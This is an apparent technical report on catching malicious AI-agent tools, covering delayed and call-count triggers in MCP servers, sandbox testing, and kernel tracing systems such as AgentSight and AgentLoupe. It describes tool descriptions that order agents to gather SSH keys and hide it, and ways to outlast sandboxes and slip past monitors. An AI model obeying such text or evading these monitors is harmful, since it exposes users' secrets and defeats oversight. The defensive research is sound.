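The delay of 48 hours is realistic. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes a worm that spread in February 2026 through 19 npm packages with names similar to those of real ones and added a malicious MCP server to its victims' machines. Its second stage normally started 48 to 96 hours after the first, and even the shorter delay is 192 times SkillDetonate's limit. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Socket concluded that the attackers had delayed the more noticeable operations to outlast short sandbox tests. The worm stole cryptocurrency keys immediately, however, so even a one-minute test had a chance of catching it. An attacker who delays everything risks losing access to the victim before stealing anything.

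If a skill starts a child process that sleeps for two days before reading any files, that process is already in the container when the agent finishes, and a sandbox could list it for a reviewer. SkillDetonate's two rules don't cover this case, since an idle process neither leaks marked data nor writes to a forbidden folder. Harmless skills also leave processes behind, so a leftover process is a better reason to keep watching the skill than to reject it.

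### Deadbugz: waiting for the third call

Hidden behaviour can also be set to start at the nth tool call. A test must then make at least n calls to trigger it, however long the test lasts.

A campaign in August 2026 used such a trigger. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes an MCP server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, changed the tool descriptions it sent to the agent. The new descriptions contained instructions to look for SSH keys, cloud logins, command histories and similar files, and to hide this from the user. Models read tool descriptions to decide what to do, so changing them in effect gave the agent new orders.

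To see the changed text, a tester had to make three calls and then request the list of tools or a stored prompt. After only one or two calls, the tester would have seen two ordinary text tools. A tester who watched the server for a month without calling it would have seen nothing.

Deadbugz did not need a hidden process on the user's machine, because the agent would have done the searching with its own tools. But a server can just as easily start a background process on the third call, and the same condition would apply.

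The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub. On 10 August, one account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the server's web address to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden Python file on the user's machine, and two were requests to list it in a directory. When Fogel reviewed them, the projects had merged none, closed 19 and left four open. He reports no victims.

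Reading the code would have worked better than a short test here. The account had published the server's source code, which contained the counter and the malicious descriptions. Pillar Security confirmed that the running server behaved the same way. But the owner of a remote server can run code that differs from the published source, so reading the source can't replace a test.

### Longer and more varied tests

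Liu and colleagues recommend watching each skill for longer, and under more varied conditions, to catch delayed behaviour. A longer watch needs more machines, because the number of containers running at once equals the number of new skills per day times the watch period in days. At 500 skills a day, a 15-minute watch takes about five containers, a 48-hour watch takes 1,000, and a 96-hour watch takes 2,000. An idle container uses memory but no model time, so this might be affordable for a large marketplace. But with a 96-hour watch, users would wait four days for every update, including urgent security fixes. If the marketplace published each skill while still watching it, the earliest users would be unprotected.

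Making more calls helps expose call-count triggers like the one in Deadbugz. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, which would be just enough to reach a threshold of three if the runs shared a counter. The Deadbugz server kept its counter in memory, so restarting the server for each call would have kept the count from passing one. More runs also use more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. One SkillDetonate run uses about 14,000 tokens, so ten would use about 140,000. A tester also doesn't know the threshold, so a tool that behaves normally for ten calls could still turn malicious on the eleventh.

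A sandbox can speed up the wait by reporting a later time to the skill or by shortening its pauses. A two-day delay then takes seconds, but this can break legitimate programs, because security certificates and network connections depend on the clock. It also doesn't set off a trigger that counts calls or waits for a codeword. Liu and colleagues note that malware may check the time to find out whether it is in a sandbox, and an altered clock could reveal that it is.

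Fogel suggests a check that works for any threshold, as long as the attack changes the tool descriptions. When the user approves a server, the agent application stores a fingerprint of its tool definitions. If the definitions later change, the application asks the user again before the changed tool can affect sensitive actions. Users would also get these prompts when legitimate servers change their tools. The check would not catch a background process that starts at the third call, because the tool's description could stay the same.

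Finally, a defender can keep recording after installation, while the user works with the agent. The recording then covers real calls for as long as the tool is in use. But the user's real files are also exposed, so an alert may come too late. Harm can also occur long after the action that caused it. In one test for *AgentSpy*, a skill's script added an attacker's server to the places where a project's code could be uploaded. The monitor raised no alert because it reacts only when an action crosses a boundary, and the agent never uploaded anything to that server. The altered setting stayed in place, so a later upload could still send code to the attacker.

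### Connor: testing MCP servers in a simulated application

SkillDetonate tests skills, while *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Connor, a system for MCP servers that run on the user's machine. Connor first checks the command that would launch the server. A language model then infers each tool's purpose from its description, and another step writes realistic user requests for the tool.

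Connor sends these requests to an agent in a simulated application with 13 built-in tools, such as tools for running commands and reading files. For each call, Connor records which of the server's functions ran, extracts the parts of their code that affect security, and has a model summarise them. Another model compares the behaviour so far with the tool's purpose, then allows the step, issues a warning or blocks the server. This model's input includes earlier steps, so it can connect a password read in one step with an upload in the next.

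Huang and colleagues tested Connor on 134 malicious servers, 114 of which they wrote themselves, and 130 harmless ones. Connor missed 12 of the malicious servers and flagged two of the harmless ones. Tencent's scanner, which also appeared in the MalTool test, caught the same share of malicious servers but flagged about 27 harmless ones.

Connor was then run on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces. It flagged nine, two of which were malicious. One of them, mcp-pdftool-plus, opened a reverse shell from its PDF-reading function. The other, mcp-server-todo, returned a to-do list with instructions for the model to call a second tool, which searched for cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attacker. Tencent's and AntGroup's scanners found the same two servers, but raised 165 and 577 alerts respectively.

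Several of Connor's false alarms came from the test itself. When a tool failed because code or a package was missing, the agent tried a workaround, such as downloading the package, and Connor flagged this as suspicious.

Connor gets much of its evidence by reading code. Without the code summaries, it caught only 28% of the malicious servers instead of 91%. Reading code makes it less dependent on the watch period than SkillDetonate is. If a function that runs during the test contains code that will carry out a theft two days later, Connor can read that code immediately. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss malicious code that the test doesn't trigger, and attacks that need several tools in a particular order. It might also miss a remote shell like the one in the malicious PyPI servers, because the servers' start-up code opened that shell, whereas Connor examines the functions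 that tool calls trigger.

Connor also requires servers that run without set-up. Only 1,802 (13%) of the 13,526 servers that Huang and colleagues collected were Python or JavaScript servers that met this condition. Servers that need a password or an account, which may be the most attractive to a thief, would have to be set up by hand. Connor can instead run as a go-between in a real agent application and follow the user's actual sequence of calls.

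### Combining a sandbox run with a scan

The analyser in *The Devil Wears Markdown* also combines a scan of a skill's files with a sandbox run. It checks the files against about 58,700 rules, then runs the skill once for up to 300 seconds while recording system calls, network traffic and changes to files. A group of language models gives a verdict based on both results.

SkillDetonate's agent is told not to do anything harmful. If a skill tells it to upload a password, the agent skips the step and records the instruction and its reason for refusing. The instruction counts against the skill if it can be traced to one of the skill's files, but the refusal alone doesn't. This helps with SkillDetonate's most common failure, in which the agent doesn't follow the malicious instruction and so there is no harmful action to record. Hidden code in a script the agent believes is safe remains a problem.

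The researchers used the same skills on which they had tested Cisco's Skill Scanner, and gave the language models different evidence about them.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files only | 54 | 21 |
| Files and scan results | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Files, scan results and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

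The sandbox record made the biggest difference. The scan results alone made the models flag too few skills as malicious, but together with the sandbox record they helped the models find five more malicious skills without adding a false alarm.

One of the five false alarms was over research-lookup, a skill that installs a vendor's program from the web and uses an API key to log in to a service. Its risk score from the sandbox record was 27.5, below the threshold of 35. Despite this better evidence, the models misread the skill's ordinary behaviour as malicious, with a final score of 92.

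*The Devil Wears Markdown* warns that "a benign dynamic result does not prove the absence of malicious behavior". A skill may do harm only after a delay, or only when it has a particular input, a login or an outside service. The agent may also act differently in another run. Each skill was run only once, so nobody knows how often a second run would have changed the verdict.

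## AgentSight and AgentLoupe: tracing processes while the agent works

To catch a tool that turns malicious after installation, a defender has to keep recording activity on the user's machine. Two research systems for Linux, AgentSight (2025) and AgentLoupe (2026), continuously record what processes do and try to connect each action to the exchange between the agent and its model that led to it.

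The agent's own transcript can't replace such a record, partly because an attacker can forge entries in it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session.

### Rebuilding a process tree from events

Process-lifecycle monitoring mainly records when processes start, start other processes, switch to running a different program, access files, make network connections and exit.

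On Linux, creating a process and changing the program it runs are separate events. Elastic's *The Linux process and session model as part of security alerting* describes the usual sequence. A process copies itself with the system call fork or clone. The copy then calls execve, which replaces its program with another one. When someone types "ls" into a shell, for example, the shell copies itself and the copy calls execve to run ls. A process can change program several times and keep the same PID.

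A monitor therefore needs more than the PID to identify what ran. Tetragon, a monitor that uses eBPF, gives each program run its own execution ID. According to Tetragon's *Process lifecycle*, the record of each start also contains the program's path, arguments, start time and parent. In an example from Tetragon's documentation, a Bash shell and the download program curl both have PID 52699, because the shell replaced itself with curl about three milliseconds after it started. Their execution IDs differ, and curl's record lists the shell's execution ID as that of its parent.

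The weather tool from the first section, which leaves an idle "sleep" process behind, would produce a record like this. The times are invented. Process 4210 is the weather server and process 4200 is the agent application.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.00 | Creation | 4210 creates 4214 |
| 12:00:00.01 | Program change | 4214 becomes curl |
| 12:00:00.02 | Creation | 4210 creates 4215 |
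| 12:00:00.03 | Program change | 4215 becomes sleep 3600 |
| 12:00:00.05 | Connection | 4214 connects to the weather service |
| 12:00:00.40 | Exit | 4214 ends |
| 12:05:00.00 | Exit | 4210 and 4200 end |
| 13:00:00.03 | Exit | 4215 ends |

At 12:30, the process list shows sleep as a child of process 1. The event record still shows that the weather server created it, because a creation record doesn't change when the parent ends. The record would also show any intermediate process that the tool used to detach sleep.

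To follow a process tree live, a monitor can keep a set of PIDs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in Argus, a system for stopping agents that have followed an attacker's instructions. The set starts with the agent and its existing descendants. When a process in the set creates another, the monitor adds the new process. It removes a process when that process exits, so that an unrelated process that later gets the same PID isn't tracked by mistake. Orphans and detached processes stay in the set until they exit. But a process that was already an orphan when the monitor started is no longer a descendant of the agent, so the monitor would miss it. It's therefore best to start the monitor before the agent.

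A GitHub user asked for a change to sysdig, a Linux monitoring program, because it lost track of child processes once their parent exited and process 1 became their new parent. Filtering by session number can also miss a child process that starts its own session, according to another GitHub request, for the monitoring library libsinsp.

MITRE's *Masquerading* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers malware that deliberately breaks the process tree. It suggests looking for parents that exit soon after creating a process, and for processes adopted by process 1. It also notes that administrators commonly break the tree when they run scripts. With a record of process creation, a defender can look up where an adopted process came from instead of treating every one as suspicious.

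Recording system calls also leaves gaps. Elastic notes that io_uring, a newer Linux interface, lets programs read and write files and network connections without a separate system call for each operation. A monitor that hooks only the ordinary calls would not record those operations.

### How AgentSight matches requests with actions

A process tree shows that the agent's weather server opened a file, but it doesn't show what the user or the model had asked for. An application log shows the request but not the file being opened. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both the requests and the process activity, then matches them.

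The agent's traffic with its model is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it on the machine, just before encryption and just after decryption. It attaches eBPF programs to the functions SSL_write and SSL_read in common encryption libraries, which requires no changes to the agent. Other eBPF programs record program starts, file openings, connections and other system calls. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.

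AgentSight uses three signals to match the two streams:

1. Process tree: the process that acted descends from the agent.
2. Time: the action came shortly after a response from the model. AgentSight uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the model's response reappears in a system call.

A second language model, which Zheng and colleagues call the observer, then reads the matched trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

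A weather tool asked for Oslo's temperature might start a child process that copies the user's cloud login. If the child opens the login file immediately, the process tree and the timing both connect it to that request. The arguments don't match, because the model never mentioned a login file, so an observer that reads the trace has good reason to be suspicious. If the child waits an hour first, the file access falls far outside the time window. The process tree still connects it to the agent, but AgentSight can no longer use timing to match it to a request.

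The approach also depends on finding the encryption functions. Kashyap and colleagues, whose system uses the same technique, note that programs with built-in encryption code, which is common in Go and Rust, don't expose these functions. AgentSight could presumably still record what such an agent's processes do, but it would have no model traffic to match with that activity.

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead on three tasks with Claude Code, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSight increased the time for understanding a code repository by 3.4%, writing code by 4.9% and compiling a project by 0.4%. The average increase was 2.9%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "less than 3%" overhead.

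AgentSight tests detection with one attack. An agent had to download and build a program whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent /etc/passwd, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the observer concluded with high confidence that this was an attack because the actions didn't fit the stated goal.

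The other two case studies were about performance. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. In the other, six coding agents delayed each other by locking files the others needed.

AgentSight recorded an attack in enough detail for a model to recognise it. None of the three cases involved a malicious tool or a process that outlived its call, and Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often the observer misses attacks or raises false alarms. The documentation of a later version, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, describes the same basic approach.

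### Work hidden in a thread

The methods above record a hidden thread's activity under the tool server's PID, but the kernel does distinguish threads. Each has its own number, from the same range as process IDs, according to the GNU C Library's *Process Identification*. An eBPF program can get the thread's and the process's numbers in one call, as eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_get_current_pid_tgid* explains. Confusingly, the kernel calls the thread's number the PID and the process's number the TGID (thread group ID).

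Some monitors also record the creation of threads. In North Pole Security's *Linux Telemetry Schema*, the record of a new task includes whether it joined its creator's thread group, which would make it a thread of the same program. A monitor can therefore record that thread 4230 of the weather server opened an SSH key.

The thread number alone won't show whether the work was hidden. Many servers pass requests to worker threads, so legitimate work also comes from threads other than the main one. A server can also do background work in its main thread between requests, as Node.js programs commonly do with timers. Legitimate and hidden work would then have the same thread number.

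A more useful test may be whether the tool server reads files or opens connections when no call is in progress. No published work seems to have evaluated this test on agent tools, so the rest of this discussion is based on reasoning rather than reported results.

Suppose call i begins at time aᵢ, when the application sends the request, and ends at bᵢ, when the server returns the result with the same ID. A file access or new connection at time t is out of place if there is no call for which

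aᵢ ≤ t ≤ bᵢ

A monitor could get these times from the server's standard input and output. AgentSight may already be able to supply them, since eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25* points to set-up instructions for MCP over these channels. If the call about Oslo lasts from 12:00:00.0 to 12:00:00.4 and the server opens an SSH key at 12:07, the test raises an alarm regardless of which thread opened the key.

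The test would also have caught the malicious PyPI servers, which opened their remote shell at start-up, before any call. If Checkmarx is right that the npm server's second shell opened during a call to run_command, that connection began at a permitted time. To catch it, a monitor would also have to check for connections that stay open after the call that created them.

Harmless servers would also set off the alarm. A weather server might download and cache new forecasts every ten minutes to answer quickly. Keep-alive messages, which stop an idle connection from closing, wouldn't count as a new connection, but reconnecting after a drop would. Other servers renew login tokens, check for updates, write logs or watch files for changes. Work that continues after the user cancels a call would also look suspicious.

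Comparing a server's idle activity with its activity during calls would remove some of these false alarms. The weather server's cache updates use the same files and weather service as its normal answers, but reading an SSH key or contacting an unfamiliar address would be new. The user would still have to approve some harmless exceptions, such as a server that gets its updates from a separate address.

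Trace identifiers could help link delayed work to the call that caused it. According to AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, the July 2026 version of the MCP specification standardizes the names of the request fields that carry these identifiers. An honest server can pass them on to its later work, but because the server decides what to pass on, an identifier doesn't prove that the work was legitimate.

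The test can't separate hidden work from legitimate work that happens during the same call. A busy server may have almost no idle time to examine. The test is also of little use for a skill's script, which runs only while the agent needs it.

### How AgentLoupe traces a job that runs an hour later

AgentSight follows processes that descend from the agent, so it can miss a scheduled job, which descends from the scheduler. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can also follow work through files and network connections.

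AgentLoupe reads model traffic in the same way as AgentSight. When it recognises a new prompt, it assigns a label, a number that identifies the interaction, to the thread that sent the prompt. The label then spreads according to fixed rules:

- A new process or thread inherits its creator's label.
- When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label.
- When a process opens or executes a labelled file, the process gets the label.
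- When a labelled process connects or sends data through a socket, which is one end of a connection, the socket gets the label. A process that receives the data gets it too.

AgentLoupe attaches the label of the process involved to every event it records. An investigator can select a label and read everything that followed from the corresponding interaction, without guessing from times or file names which events are related.

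Bao and colleagues tested this on an attack that uses cron, a traditional Linux scheduler. An attacker asks the agent to install an hourly job that opens a reverse shell. The events would look like this if the interaction had the label 7:

1. The agent sends the prompt to the model. AgentLoupe gives label 7 to the sending thread.
2. The agent starts a shell to carry out the model's response. The shell inherits label 7.
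3. The shell writes a script and adds an entry to the crontab, the file that lists cron's jobs. Both files get label 7.
4. The agent exits. The labels remain attached to the two files.
5. An hour later, cron opens the crontab. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent and had no label, but it gets label 7 from the file.
6. Cron starts a shell, which inherits label 7 and executes the labelled script.
7. The script opens a network connection. AgentLoupe records the connection with label 7.

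A process tree would show only that cron started a shell, which is what cron normally does. The label connects that shell to the original prompt because the crontab and the script both carried it.

AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries for this attack. A language model read the trace, gave the attack a threat level of 5 with a confidence of 0.95, and identified both the scheduled job and the reverse shell. The reverse shell connected back to the same machine, so the test didn't involve an outside server.

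The second test used two agent sessions. In the first, the agent added an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for project guidance. The instruction was to run a certain command whenever a user made an ordinary request. In the second session, an agent read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the label on the file, and the language model again reported an attack.

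### Where the labels may be missing or spread too far

Both tests involved an agent that ran commands itself. Bao and colleagues don't report a test with an MCP server, for which the rules might work less well. The agent application often starts its servers before the user has typed anything, when there is no label to inherit. It then sends each call through a pipe, a channel between two processes, and the published rules don't mention pipes. If AgentLoupe doesn't cover them, a server's file accesses could be missing from the trace of the interaction that caused them.

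Labels can also spread to unrelated work. In the cron example, cron has label 7 after it opens the crontab. Under the published rules, the next job it starts would inherit the label, even if that job is the user's weekly backup. Systemd could also get a label through the socket where it receives requests for background jobs. Every service it started afterwards could then inherit the label, which would soon be of little use for working out where a process came from.

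AgentLoupe has several safeguards against this. It starts a new label for each new prompt and records a link to the old one, so a long session doesn't merge into a single trace. A label can't replace a newer one or overwrite one from another session. Users can also make labels expire after a set time or exclude certain files and programs. But an expiry time short enough to keep labels from spreading could also erase the link to a job that runs a month later.

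Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains and that they haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing. Two case studies are too few to estimate either rate.

It's also hard to say how much better AgentLoupe is than AgentSight in practice. Bao and colleagues timed both on the same machine but didn't run AgentSight on the two delayed attacks, inferring from its design that it would have lost track of both. The inference is convincing for the cron attack, since AgentSight doesn't follow cron and its time window is at most half a second. For the two-session attack, they accept that AgentSight would record both sessions, and an observer model that read the two traces together might notice the connection, though nobody has tested this.

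Labels add moderate overhead. The next table gives the average of five runs for each task, with Claude Code as the agent. In the fourth column, AgentLoupe recorded events but didn't pass on labels.

| Task | Time without a monitor | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing on labels | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 167.1 seconds | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.4 seconds | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
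| Compiling a program | 23.0 seconds | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from passing on labels. This added almost 8% to the running time when compiling, which creates many processes and files in a short time, but the delay was less than two seconds. The −0.1% can't be a real speed-up, so differences of about a percentage point are probably noise. Most users wouldn't notice any of these delays, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

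### What Agent-Warden does when a process exits

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows work through files, but with a simpler marker that records only whether a process or file has a link to the monitored agent. Agent-Warden doesn't read model traffic, so it can't link an action to the request that caused it. It doesn't record network connections either.

If m is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one, each event updates the receiver v from the source u:

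m(v) ← m(v) OR m(u)

A marker can therefore spread, but this rule never removes it. Four kinds of event trigger the update:

| Event | Source | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A process creates another | Parent | Child |
| A process writes to a file | Process | File |
| A process reads a file | File | Process |
| A child process exits | Child | Parent |

AgentLoupe passes on the label as soon as a process opens a file, whereas Agent-Warden waits until the read or write succeeds. Waiting should avoid some false links, such as those from a program that opens a file but never reads it.

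AgentLoupe's published rules have nothing like Agent-Warden's rule for exits. Agents often use short-lived helper processes, and Cui and colleagues want the rule to preserve the connection between a helper's work and its parent. If an unmarked program starts a helper that reads a file the agent wrote, the program also becomes marked when the helper exits. The program may have ignored everything the helper did, so the marker means only that the agent could have influenced it. Cui and colleagues accept this risk of false links to miss fewer real ones.

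The exit rule works worst for orphans, which are common in hidden background work. When an orphan exits, its parent is no longer the process that created it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may then link the orphan to systemd or another program that adopted it. Without an exception for systemd, the rules would mark it and every process it later started. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

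Agent-Warden also gives all the threads in a process the same marker. If a server has a hidden thread, the marker can show that the server is linked to the agent, but not which thread did the work.

Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a prepared chain of events in which an agent's script wrote a file, another program renamed it, and an independent script on the same machine later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two software versions and two processor types. The test didn't measure false links on an ordinary machine. In a separate test with bursts of process and file activity, Agent-Warden increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

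The file markers exist only in memory, so a reboot erases them, and the kernel may also discard them when memory runs short. AgentLoupe stores its labels in kernel memory too, so a reboot would presumably erase them unless something saved them. This is a serious gap in detecting persistence, because a malicious service or scheduled job can start again after the reboot without the markers or labels that would show its origin. A saved event log would still show who wrote the file, but an investigator would have to connect that record to the restarted process by hand.

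The designs of the three monitors suggest how each would handle different kinds of background work, but experiments directly support only the entry for AgentLoupe and the crontab.

| Background work | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detached process started by a script | Linked to the agent | Linked to the model interaction | Linked to the agent |
| A job in the crontab | Not linked | Linked to the model interaction | Linked to the agent once cron reads the file |
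| A job requested from systemd through a socket | Not linked | Linked if the socket rule covers the request | Not linked |
| A job that starts after a reboot | Not linked | Probably not linked | Not linked |

### Deciding whether a trace is malicious

Even a perfect trace would show only what happened and where it started. A backup tool and a malicious program can both read a login file, compress it and upload the result. Determining which one the user wanted requires a separate check, which can use a written rule, a language model or both.

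*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), like AgentLoupe, attaches labels to processes, files and connections and passes them on. Written rules then state what a labelled process may not do. For example, a process that has read a project's password file may not connect to an outside address. If a process breaks a rule, ActPlane can block the action, end the process or warn the agent. Companies can also write alert rules over process events for all their machines.

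ActPlane was tested on 190 recorded sequences of agent actions, 114 of which broke a rule. It detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34 to 40% for three systems that check only the agent's tool calls. Those systems missed almost all violations where the forbidden action was inside another program with a harmless-looking name, but ActPlane detected many of them because it follows the processes. The violations were ordinary ones, such as saving code before testing it, so the results don't show how many malicious tools ActPlane would catch.

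ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, and in 17 of those cases the cause was an overly broad rule, not the tracing. A language model had translated the rules from plain English. When the model was allowed to correct the rules that had missed violations, the detection rate rose to 94.7%.

Argus combines fixed checks with a language model. It first works out from the user's request which files and addresses the task needs. If the agent or one of its descendants tries to send data to another address, or to change a file outside the project, Argus pauses the process. A small language model then decides whether the action fits the request, and Argus ends the process if it doesn't.

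Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models as the agent, on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. Between 61% and 100% of the attacks failed, depending on the agent's model. The model that reached 100%, Claude Opus 4.7, already resisted 92% of the attacks without Argus, so Argus added only eight percentage points. Argus raised false alarms in 0% to 27.9% of the harmless scenarios. It used the same settings and the same judging model each time, so its error rate depends heavily on how the agent works. It did worst when an attack used ordinary web requests and file reads, which the agent also needed for its real task.

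Another weakness of using a language model to judge traces is that an attacker may have written some of the file names and commands in the trace and included text meant to influence the judge. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a deployed coding agent's permission monitor, which received text that the agent controlled. Argus tells its judging model to treat any request for approval in the trace as evidence of an attack. This is sensible, but it still relies on the model following the instruction.

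Either kind of judge must also allow for processes the agent itself leaves behind. Li and colleagues found that a coding agent's task ID can refer to a wrapper, a small program that starts the real one. When the agent reports that it has stopped the task, the real program may still be running.

It may be easier to judge a request to schedule a job than to trace the job once it runs. The crontab is normally outside the project folder, so Argus would pause a process that tries to change it and check whether the user had asked for a scheduled job. If the judging model approved the change by mistake, Argus could not catch the job when it ran, because it follows only the agent's process tree.

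## An Elastic investigation of background services started by a coding agent

Monitoring software on company computers can raise an alert when an agent sets up a job that will run later. In July 2026, software made by the security company Elastic raised such an alert on a developer's Mac, and Elastic reconstructed four days of activity on the machine. Processes started by Claude Code had made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and installed background services to keep it reachable. Elastic couldn't tell whether this was an attack.

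The background services were LaunchAgents, which are unrelated to AI despite the name. A LaunchAgent is a macOS settings file, kept in a particular folder, that makes launchd start a program when the user logs in. The file can also make launchd restart the program if it stops, or run it at regular intervals.

The laptop's program was reachable through a network tunnel. Tunnel software opens an outgoing connection to a provider, which assigns a public web address and passes visitors' requests back through the connection. Like a reverse shell, a tunnel gets past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. Developers use tunnels to show other people a website running on their own machine, and attackers abuse the same free services.

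### Four days on one Mac

Elastic's analysts found this Mac on 23 July through two searches. One started from a domain that VirusTotal data marked as suspicious and that a descendant process of the agent had contacted. The other started from a group of behaviour alerts, including one from the rule "Persistence via GenAI Tool". The analysts then reviewed the earlier records.

On 20 July, Elastic's software had classified a VPN program on the Mac as a malicious file, and it later flagged a second one. Elastic notes that such classifications can be false alarms. On 21 July, a shell ran a Python script from a temporary folder, and the script contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data rather than send it. The same day, the ordinary utility cat changed a file in which Claude Code keeps notes about a project, though the agent may have been updating them itself. On 22 July, the number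 of child processes started by agents jumped.

Elastic divides the activity of 23 July into stages, without giving times of day:

1. Claude Code sessions ran with an option that let the agent skip permission prompts, so the user had to approve fewer actions.
2. A shell below Claude Code requested the login page at a public tunnel address until the page answered. It then sent a username and password and fetched a spending summary. A similar command fetched spending and advertising figures through a second provider's tunnel.
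3. The session started cloudflared, a tunnel program from the internet company Cloudflare, to publish a service running on the laptop. Elastic's software also flagged a copy of ngrok, another tunnel program, in the project folder.
4. The session installed LaunchAgents whose names suggested a server, several tunnels and a "watchdog", which launchd was to run every 60 seconds. It then checked that the login page still answered.
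5. The session searched the process list for related programs.

The shells would end with the agent's session, but the LaunchAgents could outlast it because launchd would start their services again at the next login. Elastic first recorded ngrok under a shell in the process tree and later also under launchd. macOS also moves orphaned processes under launchd, but one of the LaunchAgents had ngrok in its name, so launchd had probably started ngrok there itself.

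### What each alert could not show

None of the rules covered the whole sequence.

| Alert | What it recorded | What it could not show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | VPN and tunnel programs | Who wanted them, and why |
| Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection | A script contacting an analytics service | Whether the script was part of the developer's work |
| GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution | Processes started by agents | Which of them mattered, since the rule also records routine commands |
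| Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain | Contact with a free tunnel address | Whose program was at the other end |
| Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service | cloudflared contacting its provider | Whether a stranger used the tunnel |
| Persistence via GenAI Tool | A LaunchAgent installed below Claude Code | What the service was for |
| Process Discovery via Built-In Applications | A search for running processes | Whether the session was checking its own services or looking for security software |

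The analysts linked the alerts of 23 July through the process tree, because the shells that logged in, opened the tunnel and installed the services all descended from Claude Code. The commands also helped. The session that logged in to a tunnel address also published a local service and checked its login page, so the password may have been for the laptop's own program, although the login alone looks like somebody using a stolen password. The records don't prove this, because Elastic had not captured the arguments of the cloudflared command and had to reconstruct it from typical use.

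### Two explanations for the same events

The events looked suspicious at first. A process had sent a password through an anonymous tunnel, and its repeated requests resembled malware checking in with its operator. The command also contained a status message in Cyrillic meaning "check", which could have come from a foreign attacker but just as easily from a developer who writes in Cyrillic.

More of the details fit the innocent explanation, that a developer had asked Claude Code to put an advertising dashboard online and keep it running. The LaunchAgents were named after an application and its tunnels, the ngrok program was in the project folder, and the session fetched business figures rather than, say, SSH keys. But an attacker who had taken over the agent could have wanted the same dashboard online, and even an honest developer would have exposed a company laptop to the internet by doing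 so.

Elastic left the intent open, calling the activity high severity but "not confirmed malware". It advises analysts to record both explanations when the evidence supports both. Elastic doesn't mention asking the developer, who could probably have settled the question quickly.

A record of the agent's tool calls would also have helped. In *13 million tool calls* (2026), Van der Meulen, an analyst at Elastic, describes a system that uses hooks in the Cursor editor to record every tool call, shell command, file read and MCP request. With a similar record for Claude Code, the analysts could have looked for the request that led to the tunnel. They would still have needed to check whether the request came from the user.

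### A rule for services that agents create

An alert rule for this kind of activity combines a change to the system with the ancestry of the process that made it. A general version might read:

*Raise an alert when a process creates or changes a service, scheduled job or start-up entry, if that process is an agent application or MCP server, or descends from one. Include the program that the entry will start, when it will start, and whether the system will restart it.*

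The monitor needs a record of process creation, so that orphaned processes still count as the agent's descendants. It has to raise the alert when the entry appears, because the program that launchd later starts won't descend from the agent. Label tracing like AgentLoupe's on Linux could link that program to the agent later, but few companies are likely to have it.

Agents also create such entries for good reasons, so the rule needs conditions that determine how urgently someone should look.

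| What to check | Raises the priority | Lowers the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The program contacts an address that is new to the user and the project | It contacts only services that the project already uses |
| Credentials | The session also opened SSH keys, browser logins or a password store | It opened no secrets, or only the login for the service it was using |
| Program | The program is unsigned or is in a temporary folder | It has a valid signature from a known publisher |
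| Survival | The program restarts at every login or keeps running after the agent exits | It runs once and ends with the agent session |
| Approval | The user had switched off permission prompts | The user asked for this service |

On the Mac, the priority would have been raised because the services survived and the prompts were skipped. The destination was harder to judge, because the tunnel providers were well known but their customer wasn't. A valid signature should lower the priority only a little, since the trojan in the altered Claude skills found in 2026 started through a validly signed updater. The rule would also have missed the better-polymarket shell, because the skill created no start-up entry.

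Elastic's published rules use several of these conditions. Elastic's *Persistence via Suspicious Launch Agent or Launch Daemon* (2026) raises an alert if the program that wrote the launch agent or daemon file is a shell, a script interpreter or a download tool, or runs from a place that malware often uses, such as a temporary folder. It exempts certain trusted programs, including some text editors. According to its notes, developers may create such files legitimately.

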